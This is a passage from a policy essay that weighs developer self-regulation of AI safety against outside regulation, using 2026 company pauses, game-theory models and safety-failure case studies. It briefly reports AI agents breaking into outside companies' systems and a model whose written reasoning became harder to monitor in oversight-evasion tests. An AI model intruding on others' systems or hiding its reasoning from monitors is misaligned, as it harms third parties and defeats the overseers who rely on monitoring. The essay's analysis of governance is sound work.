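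Investors did not punish the company either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after their stock-market debut. Newly listed shares move for many reasons, so the rise does not prove that the delay did the company little financial harm. But it is evidence that a listed company can slow down without immediately losing its shareholders' support.

Freedom Bunker says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Anthropic put off its next training run while a competitor was advancing, which is when externalists expect restraint to fail. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also releasing models that month, so neither had yet had to go long without a release while rivals advanced.

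The argument over Anthropic's sincerity goes beyond these pauses. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company over a draft bill it shared with Congress. Amodei listed choices that had been expensive for Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions very strictly, supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed other choices, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and abandoning the promise to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei listed were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

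### Conviction or pressure

An internalist can find considerable support in these events. OpenAI's researchers objected to a model that was nearly ready, and the company abandoned its release, as one would expect if colleagues were enforcing a norm. Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had no incident to account for. It had also asked for outside control before the July disclosures. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Anthropic called for compulsory third-party testing and an agency with the power to block dangerous models.

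An externalist will point out that the pauses of August and September came after models had harmed outsiders, and that in two cases outsiders brought the harm to light. Hugging Face, an AI company, detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Google's model had got into three companies in May, but Google said so only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Even Anthropic's November delay came as the company was preparing for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Each company also chose what its pause covered and when it could end.

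The order of events can't show whether developers acted on their own standards or because of bad publicity, since an incident also gives a developer information. A conscientious company that learned its models were breaking into other people's computers would stop and investigate, even if nobody else knew. How developers respond to incidents that are still secret is better evidence. Google's records for the four months between the break-ins and the newspaper's inquiry would help. If Google changed how it tested models in May, it was acting on its own standards, but if it changed nothing until September, publicity probably prompted the change.

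Anthropic found its own three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, which is more diligence than an indifferent company would have shown. But it announced them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which may have prompted the search.

January will be another test of the internalist view, when Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress to begin training. Beginning on schedule would prove little, since the work might really be finished. Extending the delay while Google releases still better models would be strong evidence for the internalist, because Anthropic would have an obvious commercial reason to begin.

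Outsiders with access to the company could report whether the work was finished. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with an employee's access. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access they have given so far falls short of this, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Unless that changes, outsiders will have to judge the reasons for a pause mainly from what the company chooses to tell them.

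### What employees did

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to a press report reposted by SoylentNews, they include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

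Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes the letter as begging for a slowdown, but in the passages it quotes, the signatories ask for the option of one. A researcher could sign the letter and keep training models. Even so, it may have changed what people in the field believed about each other. Like the landlords in Bicchieri's example, AI researchers who would accept a slower pace might wrongly assume that people at rival companies would not. A public list of signatories from competing companies makes that belief harder to maintain.

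In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and, in a post, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that the post was viewed over 172 million times. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down a few days later. Coxon's protest came from inside the field, but he made it publicly and after resigning, so it is weak evidence that colleagues can correct one another in private.

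Shortly before Thanksgiving, the Axios reporter Madison Mills found that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that Amodei confirmed part of this on 30 November, when he wrote that Anthropic had delayed its releases and its next training run.

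"Many" employees could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, and the timing does not show whether they changed the company's plans or merely agreed with them. They are also asking for much more than Google's staff did over Project Maven. Google could drop one military contract and carry on with its business, but a frontier developer that stopped training would give up its core work.

### Amodei's two essays

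In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents behaving equally badly could cause catastrophic damage. He feared such a group might exist within 6–12 months. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong.

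Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry agree on common standards and limits, and that democracies then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Within hours, Altman said he agreed. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours.

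The September essay left a large role for voluntary action. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that legislation takes time, so companies should also work together to set their own standards. But he considered regulation the most effective method because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) put more weight on law in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and regulators could block its training or release. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. No developer could train or deploy models past certain levels of ability without matching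 improvements in safety.

He also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. This is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic now imposes on itself. Under its rewritten safety policy, the company likewise does less alone than it thinks the whole industry should do.

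Amodei still defends the "race to the top" as a way for companies to persuade one another. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, competition for staff can spread a norm without officials getting involved. However, he is describing his own company's success, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice simply to make a good impression. The method also depends on practices that candidates can see, so it would do little to spread a rule about what happens inside a training run.

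### OpenAI's memo

Altman and Brockman published their memo a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They propose limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

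OpenAI favours measuring intelligence with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. Pachocki proposed this on 22 November and published OpenAI's own scores, even though they help competitors gauge the company's progress. However, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Outsiders also can't verify the scores, which come from OpenAI's internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

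According to Diario TI, the two companies differ mainly on who would decide, since Anthropic wants a law and OpenAI wants an agreement among laboratories. The memo doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, but it clearly explains why voluntary restraint is unstable. Altman and Brockman complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories meet comparable standards, and they want shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. This is another conditional preference of the kind Bicchieri describes.

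### How five companies want to be governed

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, published on 2 November, four weeks before OpenAI's memo. They found that OpenAI wants every state to require independent audits. The companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to slow or stop a release.

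| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would become the main testing body; OpenAI does not say whether it could stop a release | Independent audits under state laws |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
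| Microsoft | A new regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Testing as a condition of the licence |
| Meta | No review before release; the government would receive partly trained models and technical staff | None mentioned |

Microsoft's entry comes from a 2023 document, but the company has not abandoned that position. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business, told Axios around the start of December that there was no way forward without regulation.

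The two proposals differ most in how much discretion the companies would lose. Google's plan would have a developer certify its own model, and auditors would begin by comparing the developer's conduct with its own procedures, whereas Anthropic's would let an official refuse permission. Both companies can truthfully say they favour regulation, so we can learn little from that statement alone about how far they would accept being overruled.

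### Whether a call for law refutes the internalist view

Amodei wrote on 30 November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His statement makes strong internalism hard to defend, because he heads a company with an unusually good reputation for trying to regulate itself. It should be discounted somewhat because companies may gain from the rules they request, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismisses Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. But Amodei described his company's voluntary efforts as insufficient even though he had good reason to praise them.

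These calls for law weaken the moderate internalist position much less, because developers who ask for a rule presumably accept some of its substance. Asking for law may even be becoming a norm among AI researchers. The July letter shows that many of them support doing so, and Altman and Brockman write that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to keeping AI under human control. Such a norm would be internal in origin, although its aim would be external enforcement.

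By Hart's test, support for regulation is at best an emerging norm. For it to be a norm, researchers would have to criticise a developer for opposing regulation and treat the criticism as fair. The field is far from this, and the norm seems to have more support among researchers than among their employers. Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July letter, but Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, rejects government review before release and argues that America could lose its lead through a delay of even a month.

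Supporting law in general is also easier than supporting a particular law. According to the report that SoylentNews reposted, the companies worked hard to weaken the EU's AI Act before asking Washington for milder rules. Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden much state law, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei has since written that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. This position is more demanding, and Anthropic's lobbying over an actual bill will show whether the company holds to it.

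Several politicians have taken the internalist side. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that industries can "self-regulate", and Vice-President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should simply stop. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported that Congress had passed nothing and that the companies had only signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

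Vance has a point, since nothing prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from stopping tomorrow. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. None of the three has said what evidence would persuade him to stop. But if OpenAI followed Vance's advice, Google and Meta could carry on. If every laboratory promised to stop, they would face the same problem of trust that led the companies to ask for a law.

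## The argument that safety norms must be imposed from outside

Externalists think this lack of trust is a normal result of competition and that good intentions will not fix it. Their argument has three premises: competition puts developers that show restraint at a disadvantage, an organisation that judges its own safety slowly lowers its standards, and people who bear a risk have a right to a say in it. Someone can accept one premise and reject the others, and the right remedy depends on which they accept. A large fine, for example, may deter a reckless company without giving the public any say.

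### Why competition punishes restraint

Two developers can both want safety and still fail to provide it. In this example, each decides whether to take a precaution, such as spending an extra month on tests. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to the developer making the choice.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes the precaution | 3 | 1 |
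| Developer skips it | 4 | 2 |

If a developer's rival takes a safety precaution, the developer gets a payoff of 3 by taking it too and 4 by skipping it. If the rival skips it, the developer gets 1 by taking it and 2 by skipping it. Skipping is worth an extra point either way, so both developers skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had taken the precaution. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither developer is reckless or doubts the danger.

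An outside authority can change developers' choices by punishing those that skip safety measures. It won't catch every breach, so deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the gain from skipping is 1, that product must exceed 1 to deter. A penalty of 5 deters if the authority catches three breaches in ten (5 × 0.3 = 1.5) but not if it catches one in ten (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). A law with mild penalties can therefore deter more than a harsher one if it has more inspectors.

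Internalists can reply that a strong enough motive has the same effect as a penalty. If a developer's staff would feel worse off by more than 1 point for skipping a precaution, the developer will take it without any law, and nobody has to detect violations because the staff know what they did. Motives and penalties also add up, so a conviction worth 0.6 points and an expected penalty worth 0.5 are enough together, though neither is enough alone. That is a reason to combine them, as Baum allows, unless the penalty provokes the resentment he warned about.

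However, the temptation to skip may grow while the conviction stays the same, as Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause suggests.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, so they can punish each other for skipping the precaution. Suppose two developers agree that each will take the precaution until the other skips it, and will always skip it after that. A developer that skips first gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. The agreement can therefore hold if developers expect at least one later round on average, which is true when the chance of another round after each one is at least one half.

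This calculation assumes that rivals see every breach. If they notice only half of breaches, the chance of another round must be at least two thirds, and if they notice a quarter, at least 80%. AI developers make many of their safety decisions inside training runs that rivals can't observe. They may also expect few further rounds. A company that thinks the first developer to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

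One indifferent entrant can make the pact fail. Suppose a third developer skips every time, and each developer collects the points in the table from each of its two rivals. Each careful developer gets 3 from the other and 1 from the entrant, for a total of 4. If both also skipped, each would get 2 from each rival, which is also 4. Neither loses anything if the pact collapses, and the first to break it gets 6 for one round, so the pact fails no matter how likely another round is.

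A larger group can tolerate an outlier. With four careful developers and one indifferent one, each careful developer gets 10 a round while the pact holds and 8 after it collapses, and one that breaches the pact gets 14 once. The pact can then hold if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. Unlike a pact, a law could also bind the entrant, but only if the entrant is within its jurisdiction. An American statute would not stop a Chinese laboratory from skipping.

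Developers may be able to change these payoffs themselves. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated responsible development as a problem of this general kind and argued that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from mutual caution, lose less when a rival cheats, gain less by cheating, and suffer more when everyone cheats. If developers shared the benefits of a breakthrough, for example, the reward for skipping alone might fall from 4 to 2.5. Each would then prefer to be careful as long as its rival was, and they would only need to trust each other. Altman and Amodei say they are in this situation, which is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. But a company's word is poor evidence of its payoffs, because a developer that planned to cheat would also say it wanted to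 cooperate.

### The race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single winner. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and success is worth 1 to the winner. The value of that success to the other teams depends on their "enmity", which runs from 0, if they don't care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

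The teams' abilities vary at random between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is low, cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. If the maximum and enmity are both 1, and nobody knows how able any team is, two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. The teams gain nothing from a disaster but still run a large risk of one, because being careful makes a rival more likely to win.

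This supports the externalist's premise about competition, but developers themselves could adopt most of the remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest. They recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In the example with two teams, halving the enmity removes the risk entirely. The model has no regulator and no penalties, so it doesn't test whether a law would work better. It also has only one round, so teams can't use the threat of retaliation to sustain a pact.

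The model's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the two teams learn how able they are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. This complicates the internalist's hope that developers will watch one another. Seeing each other's precautions helps rivals keep a pact for longer, but a report on a model's safety tests may also reveal its abilities, which makes the race more dangerous. An outside inspector could confirm a company's precautions without revealing to competitors how good its model is.

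Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked when outsiders should punish unsafe development in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but a developer that ignores them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

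If ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers learn to be careful without prompting when the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, they learn to take risks, even though they would be better off as a group if they were careful. Below about 33%, they are better off as a group taking the risks, because speed is worth more than the occasional loss. A regulator that punished every skipped precaution would therefore help in the middle range and do harm in the lowest. It would also struggle to tell which range a new technology was in, since the risks become clear only after people have begun to use it.

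Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to promise one another to act safely. The other developer, or an institution such as the European Union, penalises those who break the promise. Those who never promised can take risks without punishment, but careful developers then know not to take precautions for their sake. The researchers found that this arrangement avoids over-regulation when risk is low and produces more safety than punishment alone when risk is moderate.

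Their argument works better for modest harms than for catastrophes. In the model, the risk-taker loses its own gains in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, so accepting a 30% chance of disaster can count as good for society. If a disaster could kill strangers, recklessness would almost never be acceptable. The proposal also depends on somebody punishing broken promises, which moderate externalists want too.

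### Why a body that judges itself may drift

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had recorded erosion of the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Because each shuttle returned safely, people at NASA gradually came to accept the erosion. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. Their warning was overruled, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

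The managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, unlike in ordinary corporate wrongdoing. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a critic of self-regulation by AI companies, describes a more familiar case. She recalls that Meta began to set up its own oversight in about 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. A company with honest managers could avoid that kind of wrongdoing and still drift as NASA did.

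Barkett, Graham and colleagues apply the idea of normalized deviance to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026). They describe four mechanisms and argue that all four are at work in the leading companies.

The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, so whoever wants to delay a release has to justify the delay. This pressure easily leads to false assurance from past success. Each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even though the next one is more capable and past successes are weak evidence of its safety.

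Structural secrecy is the tendency of large organisations to keep warnings from the people who could act on them, usually without anyone intending it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had long handled small faults with informal workarounds that nobody systematically reported. In AI companies, safety teams may document a problem but have no power over the release. Independent oversight erodes when inspectors grow too close to the firms they inspect, as American aviation regulators did with Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. AI developers have less independent oversight to begin with, because they define, run and enforce most of their tests themselves.

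Barkett and colleagues call their paper conceptual and preliminary. All three of their cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often drift leads to disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But they concede that, from outside, a company learning from experience could look much the same as one that is drifting, and that the full evidence of drift appears only after an accident.

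Policy revisions offer a partial test of whether developers are learning or drifting. Policies should change in response to new safety information if developers are learning, and loosen in response to competitors' moves if they are drifting. Anthropic's reason for testing less frequently is consistent with learning, but its reasons for dropping its pledge to pause are consistent with both. Comparing every developer's revisions would be more informative than examining one company's.

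Internalists can also point out that AI companies employ many people who study this kind of failure. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected, whereas NASA launched Challenger over the objections of Thiokol's engineers. Barkett and colleagues accept that the AI field is more aware of its risks than NASA was. They reply that awareness isn't enough while the structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

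A more serious difficulty for externalists is that outsiders drift too. NASA is itself a public agency, and the official inquiry into Three Mile Island blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well as the industry. These cases show the value of independence, which is different from being outside the company. A safety team that can stop a release and doesn't report to the managers who want to ship it may be more independent than a friendly regulator. Barkett and colleagues recommend both such a team and outside evaluators with their own funding and a right of access. An internalist could support the safety team, but a company that creates one can also abolish it.

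### The right to a say

People outside a careful, honest and well-run company could still object that nobody asked them whether to run the risk. Rost bases this kind of argument on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life as it pleases, without effective control, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master's goodwill lasts.

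To test for domination, Rost asks whether the people affected by a decision can in practice challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overridden. He concludes that they can't do any of these things when a frontier developer decides to release a model. When Anthropic loosened its policy in May 2025, it didn't consult the people who might bear the consequences. He rates developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on this test and on three of his five other tests.

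A developer can't rebut this argument by behaving well. If Anthropic extended its pause for a year, the public would be safer but would still depend on Anthropic's choice. The public would depend in the same way on a developer that took risks everyone would have accepted if asked.

Ramos argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk societies accept. L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes Altman as telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. He may be right, since people accept deaths on the roads for the sake of driving. But legislators set speed limits, and carmakers don't decide alone how many deaths are acceptable. According to Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026),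 the White House accord of September still leaves AI companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

Lawfare reports that 80% of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Survey respondents don't have to weigh specific tradeoffs, so this is weak evidence for any particular law, but it suggests that most people haven't agreed to let companies decide.

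An internalist might reply that customers consent by choosing to use AI. This covers a user who gets bad advice from a chatbot, but not the victim of a cyberattack who has never used one. A better reply is that outside control may not give people a say either. Rost examines six arrangements and gives none of them his top rating for protection against domination. He rates the EU AI Act "strained", partly because civil society groups lack the data they would need to audit high-risk systems. He gives Britain's AI Security Institute the same rating because developers can stop cooperating with it at any time.

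National laws also give most of the people at risk no say. A model trained in California could harm someone in Kenya, who has no vote in American elections. By Rost's test, American regulation would still be an improvement, because some of the people affected would gain control over the decision. But the argument is really one for international rules, which are much harder to establish.

The right to a say also doesn't guarantee a safe decision. Voters might choose faster progress than Amodei would, and an externalist who argues from this right would have to accept their choice.

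### Whether outsiders know enough

City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* claims that nobody in government can or should work out how to regulate AI, and that the companies will have to frame the rules. This extends the internalist claim that builders know the most about hazards, and externalists give it some support. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so each year of progress widens the gap between what companies can assess and what outsiders can. The L.A. Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, presumably because their approval reassures people without making anything safer.

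Governments can get some of this knowledge by hiring researchers and ordering companies to hand over test results. This has worked fairly well in medicine. America's Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and Rost thinks its reviewers can still assess most of them. But most of these devices do only one task and none uses generative AI, so regulators may not do as well with frontier models.

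Outsiders also don't need to know how to make a model safe before they set a rule about it. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that private firms are well placed to answer the technical question of how to oversee AI, but that only government can legitimately decide which risks to accept. A legislature could decide how large a chance of catastrophe is tolerable and require developers to show that they are below it. Someone would still have to judge whether the developers had shown this, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that enforcement is weak if the only people able to audit the models work for the companies.

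Liability requires less foresight, because courts consider harm that has already happened. Khan notes that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such cases proceed past the early stages. David Sacks, who opposes Amodei's plan, also relies on liability. In a September post that Townhall carried in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Altman and Amodei that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes unpredictable models. His position is therefore less internalist than it sounds, because it relies partly on courts, which are external to developers.

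In the two-developer example, a developer pays a liability penalty only if harm occurs and a court traces it to that developer. This may be enough to deter a developer from releasing a bad product. It is a much less convincing deterrent to catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns and no court can compensate the people killed.

### Slow rules and sudden ones

Legislators usually act after the damage is done. The *L.A. Times* column that quotes Altman gives several American examples. A court effectively outlawed hydraulic mining in 1884, after it had wrecked much of the Sacramento Valley. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the 1929 crash. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-nineteenth century, but the federal government didn't begin overseeing coal dust until 1969. The delay could be worse with AI,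 because the models may change several times while a bill is in committee. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Democrats will be able to pursue AI rules when they take over Congress in January, but President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

Sacks worries that an agency would delay the release of models. In August he called proposals to test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that the agencies that approve aircraft and drugs take years, and that China would win the race while American models waited (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

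Part of this objection is weak. Amodei wants developers to wait before they use a new model to build the next one, so he intends the rule to cause some delay. If every American developer has to wait, none of them falls behind the others. The comparison with China is stronger, because Chinese developers would be in the position of the indifferent entrant. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the American companies are and whether the two countries can agree on limits.

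Governments can also act quickly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal talks.

These interventions show that outsiders can stop a release, but they are a poor model for safety norms. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this way of governing less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. On Pettit's account, an official who can block a model at will and unblock it after a private conversation has the same kind of arbitrary power that externalists object to in a company. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer an expert agency that enforces rules set by Congress. An agency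 could revise technical requirements faster than Congress, and courts could review its decisions.

### Compliance without safety

Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can obey any set of rules and still be dangerous. They say organisations drift even while following procedures, so adding new requirements is unlikely to be enough. Before the Challenger launch, NASA held its review and managers listened to the engineers, but they still reached the wrong decision.

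It is especially easy for an AI model to pass a test without being safe. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. On one internal test of computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra. But in tests of the model's ability to evade oversight, OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. If a law had required a rate below 5% on the computer-use test, Astra's improvement would have met the requirement even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

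The same thing can happen with tests that a company sets itself, so this objection doesn't favour internal norms over external ones. Outside enforcement adds a stronger incentive to pass, which also makes it more tempting to train models or write reports for the test. Engineers who care about a rule's purpose can notice when a good score is misleading, and moderate internalists are right that no inspector can make engineers care.

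Rules can leave room for judgment. Barkett and colleagues suggest requiring companies to produce new evidence of safety for each more capable model, and requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing. They also want someone outside the management chain to consider the objections. These requirements would be harder to satisfy mechanically than a required test score, although a company could still write empty answers, and an inspector would need some expertise to recognise them.

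### Regulatory capture

Firms sometimes gain control of the agency meant to restrain them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years. Several critics on both the right and the left think AI companies are trying to do something similar.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting startups. He repeated the charge after Amodei's first essay in September 2026. He wrote that if the two companies thought their models too dangerous, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they insisted on their preferred rules first, the public would know this was another attempt at regulatory capture. He also denied that METR, which Amodei had suggested as a source of embedded evaluators, is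 independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

Townhall argues that an audit costs about the same whatever the company's size, so a large developer can absorb the expense and a startup may not be able to. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more, and Amodei's essay didn't mention it. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls that Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that a larger company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one may struggle.

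Critics on the left worry that AI companies will get rules too weak to restrain them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is a fool to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". In the same article, the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke called the timing of the companies' appeals suspicious, because Chinese models have been undercutting their prices. Von Thun and Loke both think the companies' safety concerns are also genuine.

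Mixed motives are therefore the most likely explanation, but a company's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. A rule that a company supports because it hurts competitors may still prevent a disaster. It is more useful to ask what a particular rule would do to the rest of the market.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit everyone, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. California's law works this way. A startup that trains small models avoids the cost, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for an audit. But a threshold doesn't protect every competitor. If a law required developers to monitor how people use their models, a company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply, but one that lets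 people download it could not. Such a law could hurt Meta, which publishes some of its models, even though Meta is far richer than Anthropic.

The complaint about METR is easier to address. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, people have reason to doubt the results, whoever the evaluators are. A public body could instead choose the evaluators, perhaps at random, and pay them from a levy on all developers. Anthropic has already proposed independent assessors and suggested assigning them at random, which suggests that it isn't counting on friendly ones.

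The companies have had little success so far in shaping federal law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The companies may still succeed, and a company can gain as much by blocking a strong law as by writing a weak one.

The risk of regulatory capture is a weak reason to leave safety rules to developers, though it is a good reason to be careful about who writes and enforces them. If companies can sway a regulator that holds public hearings and answers to courts, they can more easily weaken rules that they write and enforce themselves. A voluntary agreement to slow down raises the same worry about cartels, since competitors would be deciding together how fast each of them may move. Sacks could answer that he trusts markets and courts more than either regulators or industry agreements.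 That answer is reasonable for harms that customers can see and courts can compensate, but it doesn't cover the catastrophes that most of these norms are meant to prevent.

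## Who set the safety norms in other hazardous fields

Scientists and companies in several other hazardous fields have written their own safety rules, sometimes with government backing and sometimes without. To compare these fields with AI development, it helps to ask who wrote the rules, who enforced them, what happened when someone broke them, and how similar the work is.

### Physicists and nuclear fission

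In the spring of 1939, a few months after the first evidence of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing new findings about it. He had no power over them, and physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his second plan, in which physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but editors would hold back the sensitive ones until they seemed safe to release. The plan was hard to carry out, but some journals adopted it.

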